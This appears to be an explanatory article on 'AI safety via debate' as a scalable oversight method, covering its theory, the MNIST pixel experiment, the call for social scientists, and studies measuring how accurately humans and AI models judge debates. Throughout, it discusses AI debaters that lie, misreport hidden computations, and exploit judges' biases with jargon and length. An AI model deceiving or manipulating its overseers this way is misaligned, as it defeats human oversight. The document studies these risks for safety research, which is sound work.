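| Alice and Bob alternate, with more turns for longer questions | the same pattern holds over all the turns | PSPACE |

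A large sudoku is a problem in NP. It may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. When Alice gives an answer and Bob can reply, the judge could not check every reply Bob might make. The judge doesn't have to, because a perfect opponent will find a reply that refutes Alice if one exists.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and computer scientists believe it includes much more. A judge can settle questions in NP by checking a single system's proofs, and any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters.

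This result assumes that the judge has limited abilities but never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Human judges make mistakes, and a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Later versions of debate try to solve the second problem.

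Simulations that involve chance are also difficult to debate. Suppose Alice reports that a simulation of 100 coin tosses came up heads every time. The probability of that sequence is 1 in 2^100, but each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob cannot win by narrowing the dispute to one of them. Irving and colleagues found no general way to debate such simulations.

### A first test with handwritten digits

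In 2018, language models were not good enough to hold useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. After training on randomly chosen pixels, it identified 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six.

In the debates, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge. One player had to argue for the correct digit, and the other, the liar, for a wrong one. In one version, the liar named a digit at the start, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

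| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's win rate, liar names no digit | Honest player's win rate, liar names a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows the best-known result, but it compares different tasks. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, while in each of these debates it chose between two. The test was still demanding, because the honest player won an image only by beating all nine possible lies about it in separate games. When the liar named no digit, the judge chose among all ten, as it did with random pixels, and debate improved its accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

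OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the work, suggests that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes had no obvious pattern, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. This may be because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not show the black gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Debate made mistakes rarer, but the liar found the cases where the rules made a lie hard to refute.

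The experiment provides little evidence about debates between AI systems judged by people. The judge was a small classifier, and the players chose pixels, which can't be false as statements can. The players had more information than the judge, but not better reasoning. A search program, rather than a trained debater, chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not show that training would produce such strong play.

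### Answers that are hard to defend

Debates in words raise problems that debates about pixels do not. Early readers of the proposal pointed out that a limit on length favours answers with short justifications. If the debaters are each asked to write a program, they can easily show that one program is faster or smaller, but explaining why its design is better might take many pages. Training could then produce software that is fast but badly designed. A defender of debate could reply that the limit favours answers people can be confident about. The bias would do less harm if it made answers vaguer than if it made them misleading.

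Debate also puts conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence at a disadvantage, because an opponent can win by refuting a single point. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only the overconfident ones. But even a well-calibrated debater will be somewhat overconfident about many points and underconfident about others. If Alice makes 20 points and overstates ten of them, Bob can spend all his time looking for the worst one. The judge might then reject a conclusion that the evidence as a whole supports.

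A debater may also know something that its opponent cannot check. If two companies debated which one a customer should buy from, each could lie about its own production process. Two copies of the same AI system start with the same information, but one copy might run a long calculation before the debate and misreport the result, and the other might not have time to repeat it. Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, but the debater who discovers a lie would still have to convince the judge.

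### How debate might help a fallible judge

Debate could help with each of the four difficulties in asking people about their values. When a judge misunderstands the question, a debater who would lose as a result has a reason to correct the mistake. But the debater must notice it first, and the honest debater in OpenAI's debate about P and BPP did not. AI debaters trained on thousands of verdicts might learn which phrases people often misread, though a dishonest debater could exploit that knowledge.

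A judge who lacks knowledge may still follow an argument they could never have come up with. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is on page 1,729. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about objects the judge has never heard of. Suppose both accept that every A has exactly one B and every B has exactly one C. The judge can conclude that every A leads to exactly one C without knowing what A, B and C are. Because Alice said where the *first* mistake was, she can't reject earlier steps when she begins to lose. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example, since a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

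Debate can also save time, because the debaters can show the judge only the part of a long document or a 100-page answer that they disagree about. Irving and colleagues add that one debater could warn the judge about a harmful answer from the other while most of that answer remained hidden.

When the right answer depends on a community's customs, a debater can tell the judge about them. A judge from elsewhere may not know how much a trustee should return in the trust game, but a debater could quote what earlier players in that community said. If two groups have different standards, a debater could argue that no single answer suits both. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, but only if those debaters successfully argue that their ignorance is justified. Otherwise, "nobody knows" would win every debate. The judge may still favour their own group's custom,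 and the rules of debate do not determine whose custom should count.

Debaters can point out a judge's bias. If the judge is drawn to the longer of two answers, the opponent can show that the longer answer's last three paragraphs repeat its first. Askell imagines Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists known for studying such biases, telling her that her own decision was biased. Someone who does not want to be biased would reconsider and give a better answer, but someone who likes the biased conclusion might ignore the correction.

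### Amplifying good judgment or bad

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It removes the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and lets them reach conclusions they could not have reached alone. It magnifies the biases of judges below the threshold, because the debaters learn to exploit those biases. In a talk, Askell describes the threshold in terms of "rationality and goodness" and calls the idea speculative.

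The earlier calculation shows why a threshold might exist. Honesty was the better strategy because an honest debater beat a liar 70% of the time. If worse judges lowered that figure to 40%, a liar would win 60% of debates against an honest opponent and 50% against another liar, so training would teach both debaters to lie. The threshold in this simple model is 50%, and a small drop in judging quality across it would switch training from teaching honesty to teaching lying.

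Irving and Askell warn that the threshold is "only intuition". There may be a wide range of judging abilities for which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Good overall results could hide these failures, as they can with majority votes, and a system that recognised those questions would still learn to lie on them.

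Trained debaters could make this problem worse. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that they can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that people might make few mistakes on the questions they normally meet, but a debate can end on very different questions, where mistakes could be much more common.

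*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that only experiments with people can show which side of the threshold they are on. In one encouraging result, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). These judges started out wrong more often than right, so a person can hold a false belief and still be above the threshold, depending on how they respond to the arguments.

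The AI judges in the study fit the amplifier model more closely. In panels of three copies of one AI model, debate raised the accuracy of judges told to hold a true belief about the topic from 91.2% to 97.1%, and lowered the accuracy of those told to hold a false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%.

There is also evidence that debaters could exploit human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tactics such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. Neither study trained its debaters to win, and systems trained on thousands of human verdicts might find more effective tactics.

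## Why were social scientists asked to help, and what has come of it?

Debate makes AI systems honest only if the people judging it are good enough, and that cannot be shown by mathematics alone. This is the central point of Irving and Askell's 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. How well people answer questions, and which ways of asking improve their answers, depend on human reasoning, emotion and bias, so they have to be studied by experiment. Psychologists, economists and political scientists often have the training to run such experiments, which machine learning researchers rarely have.

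Irving and Askell also suggested starting at once, with people playing the AI systems' parts. AI systems in 2019 could not hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so researchers often tested alignment methods on video games and simple robotics, where problems with human judgment might never come up. In the proposed studies, two people would argue in front of a third, and the researchers would not need to know any machine learning. Researchers who study how people use computers run similar "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, though in the debate studies the participants would know that people were playing the machines.

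Each experiment would try to answer the question, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" This is hard because which strategy wins depends on how skilled the debaters are. Suppose honest debaters win 70% of debates against beginners but only 40% against practised liars. A study with beginners would make debate look safe, but an AI system would learn the practised liars' tactics during training. Researchers therefore have to let debaters practise against each other and keep the ones who win most before they test the judge. Even then, there may be a better strategy that nobody has found.

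### Choosing a question to debate

Irving and Askell list nine things they want from a task. These six matter most:

- The experimenters know the true answer. Otherwise they can't tell whether the debate reached it.
- A false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the truth beforehand. If the truth is obvious, the honest side wins however poor the judge is.
- The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, the experimenters might as well ask the judge directly.
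- The judge can check some facts. Two people who saw a coin land cannot usefully debate the result in front of someone who didn't.
- The liar has no "tells", such as a change in tone of voice or a pause to invent something. An AI system might not have them.
- A full proof is too long for the debate. If it fits, the honest debater can simply write it out.

They would also like a large supply of questions and participants, tasks that involve known biases, and realistic subjects such as science or ethics.

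It is hard to meet all of these at once. Choices between gambles, for instance, are plentiful, and people show well-known biases when making them. In one of Irving and Askell's examples, the choice is between $2 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. If the question is which pays more on average, the honest debater can show that the gamble does in one line: 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20. The dishonest debater has no reply, so we would learn little about debate from the experiment.

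Few people know enough to debate realistic questions, and those who do may be poor liars. Ethical questions are even harder to use, because people often disagree about the right answers to the ones that best test a judge's biases. Researchers need questions with known answers, so they tend towards questions of fact, even though Irving and Askell wanted a way to learn values.

### Two pilots

Their first prototype was a website where two people debated whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. Both debaters could see the picture, but the judge could not. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles to show where things were. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel to the judge, and these pixels were the only information certain to be true.

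In one example, the honest debater marks a dog's long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed one. The honest debater replies that the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick. When the liar says the ear is poking out from behind the bricks, the honest debater marks a spot where the bricks would have to end. That spot is all one colour, so there is no edge, and the liar resigns.

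The honest debater won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result. A judge could give both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest debater would describe what was there, while a human liar would struggle to invent details quickly enough, a difficulty an AI liar might not have. Irving and Askell decided not to run a full study until they had a more careful design that drew on social scientists' experience.

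The second kind of pilot used a lay judge and two experts in a subject such as physics, law, a sport or a town's customs. OpenAI staff held informal debates of this kind on theoretical computer science, first on P and BPP and then on how fast quantum computers can solve Boolean satisfiability.

The liar claimed that a quantum computer could solve a problem with N inputs in about N² steps. The honest debater said that the number of steps probably grows as 2^(cN), with c somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. For 100 inputs, N² is 10,000, while 2^(cN) is about a trillion if c is 0.4.

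To support the claim, the liar described an algorithm that starts in a known state and gradually shifts towards the solution. Each possible state of a quantum computer has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of finding the computer in that state, so the squares must add up to 1. The honest debater asked how the shift worked. The liar answered that each step subtracts a small fraction of the solution's amplitude from the starting state's amplitude and adds the same amount to the solution's.

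Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one used it to establish that the probabilities of all outcomes always add up to 1. The liar's rule breaks this requirement. For example, suppose the starting state has amplitude 0.8 and the solution 0.6. Their squares, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to 1. Moving a tenth of 0.6 from the first to the second gives 0.74 and 0.66, whose squares add up to only about 0.98. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would correct the total. The honest debater answered that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement, and the debate ended there at the word limit.

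A judge who can't assess a quantum algorithm can still square two numbers. Every judge picked the honest debater, but nobody tested whether they did so because of this argument. The question had no proven answer, so the "truth" was only what the two experts agreed on. Even informal debates like these took a lot of work. An earlier attempt, in which the debaters could take back moves to produce the best possible transcript, lasted many hours.

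### Looking for superjudges

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to help answer seven questions:

1. How well do people judge debates without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? They could compare a person's verdicts with those of experts, other judges or people who had more time. Ideally, the method would eventually work without an answer key.
3. Do people who judge well in one field also judge well in others?
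4. What kinds of training make people better judges? Practice, peer review and drawing diagrams of arguments are possibilities.
5. Which questions do people answer well, and does rewording the others help?
6. Would restricting what debaters can say make judging easier? People might do better with calm, factual statements than with emotional ones, or the reverse might be true.
7. How can people judge better together? They could vote, discuss a debate or review one another's verdicts.

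Irving and Askell's optimism came partly from research on forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because these "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years instead of falling back towards the average. Their success depended on particular methods and ways of thinking. They improved with practice and did better still in teams. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" in a similar way.

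The analogy with forecasting is weakest where debate would be most useful. Forecasting questions eventually get answers, so researchers can measure how accurate each forecaster is. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of correct answers, because developers who had one would train on it directly. Developers would therefore have to choose superjudges using questions with known answers and then rely on them for the rest.

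Whether that works depends on the third question. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over. If it doesn't, an excellent judge of physics debates may be no better than anyone else at judging a debate about what is fair.

### How an experiment could mislead

Irving and Askell had several reasons for thinking such research could succeed. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in everyday life, so they have a problem if people behave differently in the laboratory. Developers instead want the best judgments people can give, and they can train judges or stop using those who do badly. They can also give up on a topic that people judge poorly and train the system to answer "I don't know." A negative result would be useful too, because it would leave time to try another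 method or to slow dangerous development through policy.

They also suggest that researchers may not need to prove that a form of debate works, only that it works better than another. But the better form may still not work. If honest debaters beat liars 45% of the time under one set of rules and 35% under another, the first set is better, yet training under either would teach the debaters to lie because honesty wins less than half the time.

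Their main worry was that an experiment would make a method that doesn't work look successful. Human debaters increase this risk because they may lie badly. Outside law, politics and philosophy, few experts have practice making up a misleading but consistent story. If only the liars perform poorly, the honest side will win for a reason that may not apply to AI systems. Researchers can train the liars, but may have to retrain them whenever the task changes.

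The findings would also have to apply to AI systems that don't exist yet. Irving and Askell reply, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This argument is more convincing for biases and limits on attention than for values, which can change over time, perhaps because of AI itself. If a method worked, using it on a very advanced system might require thousands or tens of thousands of people, some of them supervising the others.

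### Which social scientists?

Irving and Askell named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, along with neuroscience and law. They did not mention anthropology or sociology, though they gave the list only as examples.

*AI's social sciences deficit* (Sloane and Moss, 2019) cites the proposal in a broader criticism of how AI researchers use social science. Sloane and Moss argue that engineers also need qualitative research, such as interviews and long observation, and that it is misguided to treat social issues only as quantities to measure in abstract laboratory settings or thought experiments. An anthropologist might learn why people in one community expect a trustee to return half the money and what happens to someone who keeps it, which an experiment that marks each verdict right or wrong would not show.

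The criticism of the choice of fields is fair, but some questions need numbers. Researchers have to count wins to find out whether honest debaters beat liars more often. Sloane and Moss do not ask them to stop counting, and qualitative and quantitative research can support each other. OpenAI learned most from the P and BPP debate by finding out how a judge had understood the question, which a win rate would not have shown. Qualitative research could also help before an experiment on values begins, when researchers have to decide which answers to mark as correct and whose view should settle that.

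AI researchers still seem to do little of this work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) used ideas from anthropology, philosophy and other social sciences to examine 94 alignment papers. It concludes that the field has not studied closely enough what human values are or whose values AI should follow.

The call also created fewer jobs than its title might suggest. While Irving was at Google DeepMind, a computational cognitive scientist guessed in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* that there were between zero and two suitable openings a year. Employers wanted people with doctorates who had run experiments on humans and could program. One applicant to DeepMind said the early stages of the hiring process covered neural networks and coding but included no questions about research on people. The cognitive scientist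 was qualified for such jobs but not interested in them, because using people to imitate AI experiments had little to do with understanding how humans work.

### AI debaters, human judges

AI systems can now debate in natural language, so researchers have less need for human debaters, though people are still useful for long debates. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving said that models become less accurate after a few turns of arguing back and forth, while people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. He also described hiring the researcher Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people. Her experiments exposed a way for liars to win that researchers had not already found through theory.

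Researchers would still need to study the judges even if AI debaters improved. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through an enormous tree of possible arguments, in which the debaters choose which branch to follow. If people's judgments are systematically biased, even exploring every branch could lead to the wrong answer, and perfect debaters would just reach the same answer sooner. He calls this "a big issue", though some forms of debate may be able to tolerate certain kinds of error.

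The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made the problem part of its research programme. Its agenda, *Cognitive Science*, credits the 2019 paper with inspiring many of its questions. Several are about how to get better judgments from the same raters, such as whether they should discuss an answer before rating it, how long they should think, and whether they ignore AI assistants or follow them too readily. The institute also wants researchers to test newer forms of debate with human participants.

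Another of its ideas is to give more weight to confident raters. Suppose one rater is 90% sure that answer A is better, and several others are each 55% sure that B is. If their errors are independent and their confidence is accurate, each rater should be weighted by the logarithm of their odds, which is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for the first rater and ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 for each of the others. It would take 11 of the others to outweigh the first, whereas two would be enough in a simple vote. The method backfires if people are most confident where they share a bias.

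The agenda assumes that each output has a quality that someone could know in principle. This suits computer code better than disputes between groups that want different things. Voudouris and colleagues, who include Irving, take a wider view in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026). They name these five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
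- limited attention and throughput, meaning how much people can review
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- verification limited by expertise

Most of these resemble difficulties that Irving and Askell described in 2019. Attention and throughput have become more pressing because AI systems produce ever more behaviour to monitor. The 2019 list did not include counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if something had been different.

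There is now more money for this research. In 2025, the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund led by AISI that offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields including cognitive science. The government announced the first 60 grants, across eight countries, in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the fund received more than 800 applications and that the winners included projects in cognitive science and economics. Griffin does not report how many of the winning projects study human judges.

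Cognitive scientists have also tried to organise themselves. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting, which they hoped would attract anthropologists and philosophers as well as psychologists. The planned topics were what AI should be aligned with, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how using AI changes people's values, and what human feedback actually measures. Seven years after the original call, the group wrote that cognitive science had played only a limited role in building the most advanced AI systems.

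Askell left OpenAI for Anthropic, where she has worked on Claude's character. Irving went to DeepMind, then became AISI's chief scientist, and in 2026 co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that focuses on alignment theory and on using AI to automate research. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has awarded Resolution $160 million, several times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. The funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as its largest AI safety grant to date. Irving has written that he hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants. Resolution's initial research areas include scalable oversight, learning theory and philosophy, but none is devoted to how people judge.

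## How well do people judge debates?

In studies since 2022, people judging debates have picked the right side from about 50% to nearly 90% of the time. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the debaters could show the judge evidence.

### The usual experiment

Most of these studies share a design. The experimenters pick a question with two possible answers, one of which they know to be correct, and assign one answer to each debater. This guarantees that one debater argues for a false answer, and it makes the judge's accuracy equal to the honest side's win rate. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. The debaters know more than the judge, often because they have read a text that the judge cannot see.

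Researchers compare judges' accuracy with a baseline, because 70% accuracy would mean little if people could score 70% without help. Some ask people for an answer before the debate, or without one. Others use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of two answers, with a 50% chance that it is the wrong one, and the judge can ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case for RLHF, in which people rate a system that may have learned only to sound right.

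To be useful, debate has to do more than outperform consultancy. Judges could be more accurate with debate than with a consultant who is wrong half the time, but still less accurate than if they simply accepted a good model's answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing debate with accepting the model's answer.

### Debates about a hidden text

The first studies used hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text answer the questions. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as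 well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues ran longer debates with better debaters. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Because the stories were fictional and little known, judges nearly always started close to 50–50.

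| | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

Debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, yet judges' accuracy was within nine points of 92.5%, the researchers' estimate of the highest possible score. GPT-4's consultancy result looks good mainly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled judges 40% of the time.

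Accuracy alone doesn't show how overconfident some judges were. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so answering "50%" at the start scored −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is always 95% sure scores −0.07 for a right answer and −4.32 for a wrong one. If that judge is right 80% of the time and asks for three extra rounds, the average is −0.92 before the penalty and −1.07 after it, which is worse than answering "50%" at the start. Debate between people was the only condition in which the average score, −0.89, was above −1.

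Michael and colleagues also examined why judges chose wrongly. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38%, stopped after one round in 25%, and misread the question in 17%. A verdict could have several causes. Most of these faults look fixable, but the percentages are based on only about two dozen verdicts.

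AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. Irving and Askell had hoped for a way to select judges without an answer key, and this method doesn't need one. In the main test, the researchers collected 953 human judgments.

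| | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Letting people question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. That is surprising after OpenAI's informal debates, in which questions seemed to help.

The same researchers tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. With AI judges, stronger debaters made verdicts more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the true side more than the false one. Stronger consultants made verdicts less accurate. This supports the central hypothesis of debate, since optimising arguments for a judge's approval favoured the truth only when an opponent could reply. But picking the best of 16 arguments is a much weaker form of optimisation than training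 a system to win, and the models' earlier training may have made them less likely to argue for false answers, or worse at it.

The verified quotes probably matter a great deal. The judge lacked only the story, and the debaters could quote passages from it that the judge knew were real. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

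### When there is no hidden text

Debate helps less when judges already have the evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

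To see how this can happen, suppose debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers but changes 10% of the right ones to wrong. A judge who starts at 50% accuracy rises to 65%. One who starts at 80% stays there, because the judge gains 8 points and loses 8, and one who starts at 90% drops to 85%. Hiding the text keeps judges near 50%, where they have the most to gain. Judges who can read the text or already know the subject start higher, so the same debate may not help them.

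Debaters also need to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters had this advantage, and it had no effect on code and logic tasks where they didn't.

### Judges who already have an opinion

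*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, which people have strong feelings about, unlike the plots of obscure science fiction stories. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks filter air less well than surgical ones. The correct answers came from scientific papers. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, or one copy acted as a consultant.

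| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among people with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. The study's headline figure of 15.2 points for the mainstream group is the gap between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy, and half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics, the gap between the two methods was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

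Much of the harm in consultancy came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. In those sessions, people with mainstream beliefs who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about 60% of the time. Across all sessions, people with mainstream beliefs went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates, where an opponent could object.

Judges remained overconfident in both formats. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

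### Ten unfamiliar topics

The largest of these studies, which Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, analysed answers from 507 people. It covered ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. The researchers wrote ten pairs of specific claims for each topic. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim was that it funded research into such flights and gave up because they were not viable.

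Participants chose a claim, rated their confidence and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Participants could not look anything up, and each judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The researchers left out questions of value, for which they had no answer key.

The gain reported earlier, from 41.3% to 57.6%, came from the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, and it was statistically significant. Among the 80 in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start lower, so some of its gain might have been a drift back towards 50%, as would happen if people simply guessed again. The individual changes suggest that this is not the whole explanation:

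| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who were guessing again would have switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. This happened in consultancy, as we would expect if people tended to follow an adviser who was wrong half the time. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

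The 57.6% figure is 53 people out of 92, and its 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%. The study shows that debate improved these judges' answers, but it doesn't show that their final answers were better than chance. People who started with a false belief about the general topic improved most, from 20.0% correct to 44.4%, but most of them were still wrong afterwards.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. If the debate had corrected their wider belief, they should have done better on the new question too. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Final scores were similar in the two debate conditions, but with so few people the true difference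 could be more than 13 points in either direction.

### Voting and discussion among judges

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their verdicts as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

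Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the vote. Across the three conditions that supplied the voters, about 58.6% of people were right after reading a debate. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three people would be right 62.8% of the time, which almost exactly matches the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct verdicts only from 45 to 47 out of 72, so it is too early to say that weighting helps. Larger juries could do better, but only on questions where most people are right.

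Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, small groups talked online for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Discussion might still be useful in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as revealing that a judge misread the question. But these judges were as good at deciding who won when they voted separately, which is also cheaper.

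### Are AI systems better judges?

Comparisons between AI judges and people seem to conflict. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories the judges couldn't read, people were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers told it to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs.

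Prior knowledge may explain much of this. An AI judge can't know the plot of a story it has not seen, but it may have read a great deal about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues measured this by asking AI judges for an answer before the debate:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

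All but the smallest model finished far above the 57.6% that people reached, but they had also started far above people. Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss by Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Gemma did worse than chance after reading arguments from a much stronger model.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not vastly more. This would mean that Gemma was too weak to follow the arguments and Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in capability to need them. The human judges fit this explanation less well, because they presumably knew the least relative to the debaters and still benefited from debate. The researchers call the idea tentative because they did not directly vary the capability gap.

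Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief the researchers had told it to hold, but other models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A judge that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

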